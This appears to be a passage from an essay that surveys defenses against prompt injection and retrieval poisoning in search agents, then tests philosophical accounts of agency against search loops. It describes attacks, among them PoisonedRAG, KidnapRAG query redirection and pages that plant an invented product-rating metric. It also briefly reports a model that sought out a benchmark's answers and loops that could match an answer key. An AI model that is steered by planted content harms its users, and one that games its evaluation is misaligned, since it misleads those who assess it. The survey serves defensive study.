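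Stricter designs use two models. One plans and can use the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the text but has no tools, and its output goes into a variable that the first can pass along without seeing the contents. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. The planning model turns the user's request into a program, and the harness runs it with strict rules on where each piece of data may go. An attacker's text can still corrupt the data inside a variable but cannot rewrite the program.

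How much this reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little, because the order of its actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose more. If the model never sees the query results, it cannot check whether they are sufficient and try another query if they aren't.

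### What the defense costs in completed tasks

The 2025 paper argues for these trade-offs but doesn't measure them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures them on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. In every task, the agent had to change its plan in response to something it found and follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. The results below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

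| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 37.80% |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool call | 63.33% | 31.17% |
| Tool Filter: choose the permitted tools at the start | 8.33% | 4.22% |
| DRIFT: plan first, but let a checker approve changes | 30.00% | 0.83% |
| CaMeL: write the whole program first | 0.00% | 0.00% |

CaMeL's zeros are not very surprising, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan could not complete, and an agent that completes nothing gives an attacker little to hijack. The more useful finding is that only six of the 97 tasks in an earlier test, AgentDojo, required replanning. CaMeL had kept most of its usefulness on that test while blocking nearly all attacks. But a defense that failed all six tasks would lose at most about six percentage points, so AgentDojo could hardly detect the main drawback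 of planning first.

None of these tasks was a multi-hop question. A fixed plan with placeholders can handle some multi-hop questions, including the Apple Remote question, if every search returns what the planner expected.

A planner can try to prepare for surprises by writing a branch for each one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to operating a computer, and its plans became very large as a result, averaging about 51 tool calls and 52 branches for tasks in the Chrome browser. On the open web, the planner would have to foresee what any page might contain.

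*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, concludes that general-purpose agents need to replan to remain useful. Someone or something then has to approve each change to the plan. According to *APEX* (2026), a system that refuses every departure from the plan can't complete legitimate tasks that require one, while a system that judges departures as they arise does so in a context that the attacker may already have shaped.

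*ActGuard* (2026) tries to limit this problem by looking only one step ahead. Before each result arrives, the model predicts which tools it might plausibly use next. If it then picks a different tool, the system considers the mismatch when auditing the action but doesn't automatically block it. The agent can still adapt, and an unexpected email prompted by a page becomes easier to spot. But in a loop that has only search and reading tools, a search prompted by an attacker would use the same tool as any other search.

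An open-ended request can also make an attack more likely to succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran attacks on the AgentDyn tasks and grouped the results by how much the user had specified. When the request specified every action, attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time on the software tasks and 15.3% on the shopping tasks. When it left the actions open, they succeeded up to 77.8% of the time on both. The everyday errands didn't show this pattern, apparently because the agent followed much the same procedure for every request. A research question almost always leaves the actions open, since the user says what they want to know but not which pages to read.

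### Correct steps, wrong answer

A system can follow its planned steps exactly and still answer from a false document. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) demonstrated this with ordinary retrieval. For each target question, an attacker added five false texts to a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time without any change to its steps.

An attack like this needs a false text p to rank among the top k results for the question, as *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes. If R_k(q) is the set of top results for query q, the conditions for a pipeline and a loop are

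$$\text{pipeline: } p \in R_k(q) \qquad\qquad \text{loop: } p \in R_k(q_t) \text{ for some step } t$$

In a loop, the false text only has to match one of the queries, and an earlier page may have influenced that query. Luo and colleagues describe an attack, KidnapRAG, in which one document matches the first search, another leads the model to change its query, and the new query finds the false evidence. The document containing that evidence may have little to do with the original question. But a loop can also search for other evidence. Luo and colleagues cite work in which further searches often weakened the effect of a single planted page, although the attack became much stronger when the attacker could add a coordinated result to every search.

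Luo and colleagues devised the most subtle attack in their survey themselves, and it contains no instructions for a detector to find. The attacker publishes pages that introduce an invented measure for comparing products. Suppose a user asks which heat pump to buy, and the agent reads that experts now compare them by a "seasonal resilience score". The agent may decide to look up this score for each model and find that the attacker's product comes first, and every step would look like careful research.

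Luo and colleagues tested the method in 3,520 research runs on an isolated copy of web material. It made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. With the same budget, planted instructions and pages written to appeal to AI search systems had almost no effect. Neither tools for detecting injected instructions nor checks that kept the agent close to the original question stopped the invented measure. Prompting the agent to verify what it read lowered the attack's success rate but also made the reports less useful. Tracking where ideas came from preserved the quality of the reports, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the bait over several sites.

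A plan that fixed the points of comparison before the first search would stop the invented score from prompting new searches, though the model could still use the score in its answer. The plan would also stop the agent from following up a genuine measure that the user had never heard of. Someone who asks for research on an unfamiliar subject often needs to learn from the sources what is worth comparing.

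## Is control over the next step the mark of agency?

Engineers mostly settle this question by definition. They call a system an agent if the model picks the steps, and a workflow or pipeline if the designer's code does. Philosophers of action have other tests, including some that a search loop can fail and others that much simpler systems can pass.

### Definitions based on control flow

In Anthropic's 2024 developer guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang report that some customers used "agent" for systems that work alone for long periods, and others for systems that follow a script. They call all of these "agentic systems" and divide them by architecture into workflows, in which code written in advance arranges the calls to models and tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

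A model can still make important decisions inside what Anthropic calls a workflow. In one workflow, a central model divides a task into parts that nobody listed beforehand and hands them to other models. In another, one model writes and a second evaluates the result. Anthropic suggests this design for searches where the evaluator decides whether to search further. Both designs seem to count as workflows because code fixes the overall pattern, such as divide, delegate and combine.

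Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for a software library, uses a scale instead of a dividing line. It defines agency as the influence a model has on the program's flow, and rates that influence from zero to three stars. Applied to retrieval systems, the scale looks like this:

| Rating | What the model's output controls | A retrieval system at this level |
|---|---|---|
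| No stars | Nothing in the program's flow | A single-search pipeline |
| One star | Which branch the program takes | The router in Adaptive-RAG |
| Two stars | Which tool runs, and with what input | A model that makes one tool call |
| Two stars | Whether the program takes another step | ReAct |
| Three stars | Whether another agent starts work | Anthropic's research system |
| Three stars | Code that can define new tools | A model that writes its own search program |

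Tang and colleagues sort retrieval systems by how they arrange their steps: in a line, in parallel branches, in repeated rounds, by splitting a question into parts, or as the model chooses. They count only the last kind as agentic, which excludes IRCoT and FLARE no matter how many rounds they run, because the rule for repeating a loop determines only whether to continue, while an agent also chooses what to do next.

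Their review contains two tests, though. In one passage the test is who makes the decisions, and in another the "real difference" is whether the model can adjust the search path using what it has found so far. ReWOO meets only the first test, because the model chooses all the steps but can't change them in response to what it finds.

These definitions have practical purposes. Tang and colleagues want to organize a large literature, while Anthropic and Hugging Face want developers to use the simplest design that works. Hugging Face gives the example of a website for surfing trips. If every customer wants either information or a salesperson, the developer can code both routes and avoid the errors an unpredictable model would add. But a customer who has forgotten a passport, may arrive two days late and asks about surfing with insurance on the day in between needs a more flexible system. Knowing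 who controls the steps is useful to developers because it affects cost, predictability and how errors can build up.

None of this requires a theory of what it is to act. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where researchers were already using the word "agent" in 1995 without first establishing that the training produced agent-like thinking. The post adds that this does not make the name wrong. Problems arise when people treat one definition as the only one. Simon Willison, in a post also called *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their definition, and praises Anthropic for stating its own.

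There is a good argument that the engineers' label describes something real. At its third step, ReAct searched for "Front Row (software)", but no line of the program mentions that title or calls for a third search. The explanation has to include what the model computed from the question and the earlier results. In a fixed pipeline, decisions the designer made before the question arrived explain each step. ReAct's step therefore seems to belong to the system in a way that a pipeline's steps do not. If agency means that a system is the source of what it does, control over the next step looks like a good test for it.

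### Three properties that can separate

This argument combines three properties that often occur together: the model chooses the steps, the steps respond to results, and training shaped the behavior based on its outcomes. Other writers make similar distinctions. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a review of agent research, separates autonomy, the ability to direct one's own actions, from adaptivity, the ability to respond to feedback. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an Alignment Forum post, separates influencing the world from adapting to it, and treats adaptation as more important.

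The three properties can be written as

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{authorship:} \quad & a_t = h(m_t), \quad h(m) \neq h(m') \text{ for some } m, m' \\
\text{responsiveness:} \quad & P(a_t \mid q, r) \neq P(a_t \mid q, r') \text{ for some } r, r' \\
\text{shaping by outcomes:} \quad & \theta(E) \neq \theta(E') \text{ for some } E, E'
\end{aligned}$$

a_t is the step the system takes, m_t is the model's output, and h is the harness's rule for turning outputs into steps. Authorship means that a different output would have produced a different step. In the line for responsiveness, q is the question, and r and r′ are two possible results of earlier steps. P describes the whole system, so ordinary code can be responsive too. In the last line, θ(E) stands for the model's parameters after training in environment E, where its outputs have certain effects. If those effects had been different, as in E′,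 training would have produced a different model.

Five systems show how these properties come apart:

| System | Does the model author the steps? | Do the steps respond to results? | Did outcomes shape the behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded loop | No | Yes | No |
| Up-front plan | Yes, all at once | Only their inputs do | No |
| Trained rewriter | Only the wording of the query | No | Yes |
| Guess-following loop | Yes | No | Yes |
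| Redirected loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The coded loop is a program that checks a retrieved page for a product name missing from the question and searches for that name if it finds one. The up-front plan is ReWOO with a prompted planner, and the rewriter is from Ma and colleagues, who trained it for a fixed pipeline. The two loops at the bottom share a harness and the same kind of training on final answers. In one, the model settles on an answer at the start and runs the same searches whatever they return, while in the other, the results change what it does next. Both are simplified cases, since *LiveBrowseComp* found signs of guessing and of real searching in the same models.

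ReAct running on PaLM had a combination that is not in the table. The model wrote its own steps and responded to results, but it had been trained to predict text, and no successful search had changed its parameters.

### Would the system change its policy?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The definition is meant to exclude things that produce a useful result by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

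Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that p falls to 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would try to go left. This change in its policy, in response to a change in what its actions do, makes it an agent on this account.

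Replanning is different from changing policy. A mouse that can smell the cheese and has a fixed habit of heading toward it will go left on some runs and right on others. But when p is 0.25, heading toward the smell usually takes the mouse away from the cheese. A mouse that kept the habit would fail the test, even though its actions depended on what it smelled. Similarly, a search loop can choose a new query after every result while following one policy throughout.

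To apply the test to a search loop, you could change what its commands do. Suppose putting a phrase in quotation marks used to return only pages containing it, but now excludes those pages. Search-R1 with its parameters frozent might keep using quotation marks in the old way, while further training would teach it not to. Kenton and colleagues say that in general a frozen policy is not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They treat a thermostat similarly. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

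The verdict on frozen models is less clear for a language model than for a typical game-playing system. Kenton and colleagues note that you can tell a person in ordinary language that their actions now have different effects. You can do the same with a language model by adding a sentence to its prompt about what quotation marks now do in a search query. If it then writes its queries differently for the rest of the run, its way of searching has changed even though its parameters have not. Whether this is a new policy or a new input to the old one depends on how you describe the system. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. In one of their examples, a component that selects actions and another that evaluates them count as two agents in a detailed description but as a single agent in a coarser one.

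The definition also suggests an experiment in which the experimenter makes the search tool return random pages and tells the model so. If the model was searching to get evidence, it should stop or try another tool. If it keeps running the same searches, it probably wasn't running them for what they return.

### Guidance while the action is under way

A common view in philosophy is that a bodily movement is an action if it has the right kind of cause, such as the person's beliefs, desires or intentions. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 that this view is based only on what came before the movement. In his view, a movement is an action because the person guides it while it happens. The person need not correct anything. A driver coasting downhill at a good speed may do nothing for a while, but is still in control because they are ready to brake or steer.

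Frankfurt applied this to animals as well as people. A spider walking across a table controls the movements of its legs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a low-level kind of active doing. If someone pulled strings tied to its legs, the legs might move in the same way, but the spider would not be walking.

Guidance describes the difference between the two search loops well. If the first guess is right, both loops may run the same searches and give the same answer. They differ in what would have happened if the results had been bad, which a single trajectory cannot show. The up-front plan involves no guidance over the sequence of steps, because nothing in the system can add or remove a step once the harness starts to run it.

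The coded loop is harder to judge because it has a mechanism for correcting course. Frankfurt also required that we can identify the mechanism with the agent. Your pupils widen when the light fades, which serves a purpose and adjusts to conditions, but it is not something you do. You could see the coded loop's rule the same way, as a mechanism operating in a system that does not itself act. But the spider did not design its own nervous system either, so the rule's outside origin cannot be the whole reason to deny that the loop acts. Frankfurt's account does not settle which mechanisms belong to a machine.

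### Plans that stay open

Michael Bratman's 1987 account concerns agents that organize their actions over time. In his view, an intention is part of a plan, and plans are partial. If you decide to fly to another city on Friday, you have settled the day but not the hotel. The decision raises further questions, such as how to get to the airport, and rules out whatever conflicts with it. It also spares you from weighing up the trip again every hour. But the commitment is not absolute, and you should reconsider if the airline cancels the flight.

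ReAct's run on the Apple Remote question has this structure on a small scale. After reading about the remote, the model planned to find out what else controls Front Row. When the search failed, it changed the title it searched for but kept the same aim. ReWOO commits to a plan that it cannot reconsider, and that plan is partial only in that its placeholders leave names to fill in later.

A system can also be too willing to reconsider. The research agents that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes adopted an invented measure of product quality because a page had mentioned it, and based their recommendations on it. Those agents were highly responsive to what they found, but by Bratman's standard they may have lacked enough commitment to the user's original purpose to ask whether the new measure served it. Control over the next step does not by itself give a system the right balance between responsiveness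 and commitment.

Planning would be a poor test of agency in general, because many animals act without making plans for the days ahead. Bratman writes about the kind of agency that planning makes possible.

### Behavior explained by what the system learned

Fred Dretske's theory of action instead considers how a system learned its behavior. Butlin (2022) sets out and criticizes this theory in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. In the theory, an action is behavior controlled by thought, and learning must establish that control. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings. The system must learn to produce the behavior when it is in that state, and the correlation must be part of the reason it learned to do so.

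Suppose a bird pecks at things and finds that the red pellets taste good. It has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. The bird now pecks because of what the state indicates. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks its surroundings and produces an output, but an engineer made the connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer, didn't learn its response either. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin thinks part of the answer may be that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, but he accepts the requirement without fully defending it.

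Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to connect internal patterns with labels because the patterns correlated with things like pandas. It meets all the conditions but does not seem to pursue anything.

Butlin therefore adds a condition about instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's labels do not affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output can lead to a situation in which the system can get a reward, and training takes this into account. One method, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

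$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation and a′ the best action available there. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a system values its first search, for "Apple Remote", at 0.3. The search earns no reward, but it reveals the name Front Row, and the system values the best next search at 0.8. With γ = 1, the difference is 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the value of the first search goes up. The system learns to make that search because of what it leads to.

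Like Q-learning, Search-R1's training method depends on the reward that follows a whole sequence of steps. It resembles what Butlin calls Monte Carlo control, in which a system records the total reward after each choice over many complete attempts and then favors the choices that led to higher rewards. Butlin considers Monte Carlo control enough for agency, even if the system does not represent which situations its actions lead to.

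On Butlin's account, whether the trained rewriter is an agent depends on whether one output is a token or a query. The rewriter writes its query or queries, receives a score, and moves on to an unrelated question. Butlin discusses problems like this as multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A system can learn which machine pays best, but its choice does not change what it faces next, so he says such systems are not generally agents. However, the rewriter produces its text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token is an output, then its outputs do affect its later inputs, and the reward is based on the whole sequence. Butlin treats a translation system's whole sentences as its outputs, which suggests treating a query in the same way.

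Language models trained only to predict text are not agents on this account, because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs. ReAct on PaLM would therefore not qualify, although it ran a search loop and changed course when a search failed. A system trained to imitate an agent's every move does not qualify either. Butlin accepts this result because he thinks the explanation of an output matters, not just the output. A model that learns to copy its own successful searches, as in one of the comparisons for Search-R1, is harder to classify, because the outcomes of its own steps determined what it learned.

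Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about what happens when training ends. Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen policy generally cannot adapt in the way an agent must, while Butlin holds that its outputs are still actions because they result from the right kind of learning. The disagreement matters for search loops like Search-R1, whose parameters stay fixed during question answering.

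### Five systems under each account

The table shows how each account applies to the five systems. For Dretske, it uses Butlin's version of the conditions rather than Dretske's own opinion of machines. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

| Account | Coded loop | Up-front plan | Trained rewriter | Guess-following loop | Redirected loop |
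|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Workflow | Probably a workflow | Workflow | Agent | Agent |
| Hugging Face | No stars | Two stars | No stars | Two stars | Two stars |
| Tang and colleagues, by who decides | Not agentic | Agentic | Not agentic | Agentic | Agentic |
| Tang and colleagues, by whether the path adjusts | Not agentic | Not agentic | Not agentic | Doubtful | Agentic |
| Kenton and colleagues, finished system | No | No | No | No | Not in general |
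| Kenton and colleagues, with the process that made it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bratman | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it keeps to an aim |
| Dretske | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |

Anthropic's definition and Hugging Face's scale classify the two loops alike, because the model has the same powers in both, but Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts distinguish them. That difference may matter more to a user than anything else in the table, because one system uses its searches to find things out, while the other guesses and runs some searches as well.

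It is unclear how Butlin's view applies to the guess-following loop. The system as a whole went through the right kind of learning for agency, but its searches never helped it to answer during training, so reward cannot explain why it makes them. It might count as an agent whose searches are not among its actions.

Control over the next step is therefore not enough for agency on Frankfurt's or Bratman's account, and some of the other accounts don't require it. The rewriter controls no steps but meets Dretske's conditions, and together with its training process it passes the test in *Discovering Agents*. Both accounts are very broad, though. An image classifier also meets Dretske's conditions, and a thermostat considered together with its designers passes the test in *Discovering Agents*.

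For question answering, a better candidate for the mark of agency is the ability to change the next step in response to results. ReAct on PaLM would qualify, however it was trained. This criterion leaves out the history that Dretske and Butlin require, and that history helps explain why some outcomes count as success for the system itself. But a system's present behavior matters more than its history for predicting what it will do when it reads a surprising page.

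### The designer still sets the goal and the limits

A skeptic could say that even the redirected loop only carries out someone else's wishes. The user supplies the question, and the designer chooses the tools, writes the prompt and caps the number of steps. On this view, the model has more latitude than a pipeline but no more agency.

Limits like these do not seem to rule out agency. An employee can decide how to do the work even when someone else sets the task, budget and deadline. Anthropic's guide describes a maximum number of steps as a common feature of agents. Kenton and colleagues analyze a case where a human can override a system's decisions before they take effect. Their method still identifies these as an agent's decisions, because a good policy would account for a possible override.

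The knowledge that designers supply casts more doubt on a model's agency than the limits they impose. If the prompt contains a worked example of the same move the model makes, as ReAct's prompt nearly did, whoever wrote the example deserves some of the credit. A cap on the number of searches restricts the model but still lets it choose what to search for. Training on outcomes gives a system more independence in this respect, because it can learn moves its designers never demonstrated.

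### Control comes in degrees

Hugging Face describes agency as a continuous spectrum, and Tang and colleagues also say that how agentic a model's behavior is depends on how much control the model has. If agency comes in degrees, it may be a mistake to ask where it begins. On Butlin's account, too, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

That is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants a sharp line, but it does not show that control is the right thing to measure. Hugging Face's online course gives the multi-step loop three stars, while the documentation gives it two, so the stars are at best a rough ranking. Nor does a higher rating mean that a system responds more to what it finds. Responsiveness has its own scale. One way to measure it is to compare the probabilities of the model's next actions after two different results:

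$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big| \pi(a \mid c, r) - \pi(a \mid c, r') \big|$$

Here π is the policy and c is the context before the result arrives. D is 0 if the choice between the two results makes no difference to the model's next action, and 1 if the model would never take the same action after both results. Suppose that after a page that names Front Row, the model searches for Front Row 90% of the time and iTunes 10% of the time, and that after a page that names iTunes, it searches for iTunes 90% of the time and Front Row 10% of the time. Then D = ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. If the model searched for iTunes 90% of the time and Front Row 10% of the time after either page, D would be 0.

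A system that offers its model 20 tools and the power to start other agents could still have a D close to zero, while one that lets its model choose only between searching again and answering could have a high D. Hugging Face's scale would rank the first system higher. D also has a weakness, because a model that obeys every instruction planted in a page would score highly. A measure of agency would need to include whether the changes serve the system's aim.

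### Replanning without a search

A model can also appear to replan without new evidence from a search. While reasoning about a question, it may try one interpretation, reach a contradiction and switch to another.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that learn by reinforcement can meet the conditions for minimal agency, and that those that also use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A language model that writes "if I search for the program first, I can then look up its controls" may be looking ahead in a simple way, provided that the text affects what it does.

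This counts against treating control of the program's steps as essential. A fixed pipeline can give the passages it retrieves to a model that reasons at length and may change its approach several times before answering. Anthropic would still call the pipeline a workflow, because none of these changes can trigger another search. In his earlier paper, however, Butlin argues that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is not enough for agency, because nothing in such planning depends on learning.

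A model reasoning from memory can work out that its first guess was inconsistent, but it cannot discover a fact that its parameters lack. In the BrowseComp case, the model used both search results and reasoning. The idea of looking for the test itself came after hundreds of failed searches, and it seems to have come from the model's own reasoning about the question.

### Control without a lasting goal

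Even a loop that responds well to evidence may have too little continuity to be an agent. A person assembling furniture for half a day pursues one goal through many interruptions. A search loop stops once it answers its question, and unless the harness keeps a memory, it starts the next question with no record of the last one.

Within a single run, though, the question remains in the context, and the model can judge each result by whether it helps answer that question. The program around the model often provides the memory. WebGPT's harness wrote a fresh summary at every step, including the question, and Anthropic's research system saves its plan outside the model's context. Relying on external memory need not rule out agency, since people also rely on notes and calendars, but it makes the whole system a better candidate for agency than the model alone.

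How much continuity an agent needs depends on the kind of agency. Kenton and colleagues mention Richard Ngo's proposal that a goal-directed system has self-awareness, planning, concern for consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility. They describe this as much stronger than their own definition requires. A search loop may show some planning and flexibility during a run, but its goal ends with the answer, so there is little evidence of coherence over longer periods.

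There is also some doubt about which goal persists. According to Butlin, a system's goal comes from what its training rewarded, which may not be the request in its context. The user of a search loop wants to know something, but the loop may have been trained to match an official answer key. These two goals usually lead to the same searches, but they may lead to different ones if the loop can access the key itself.
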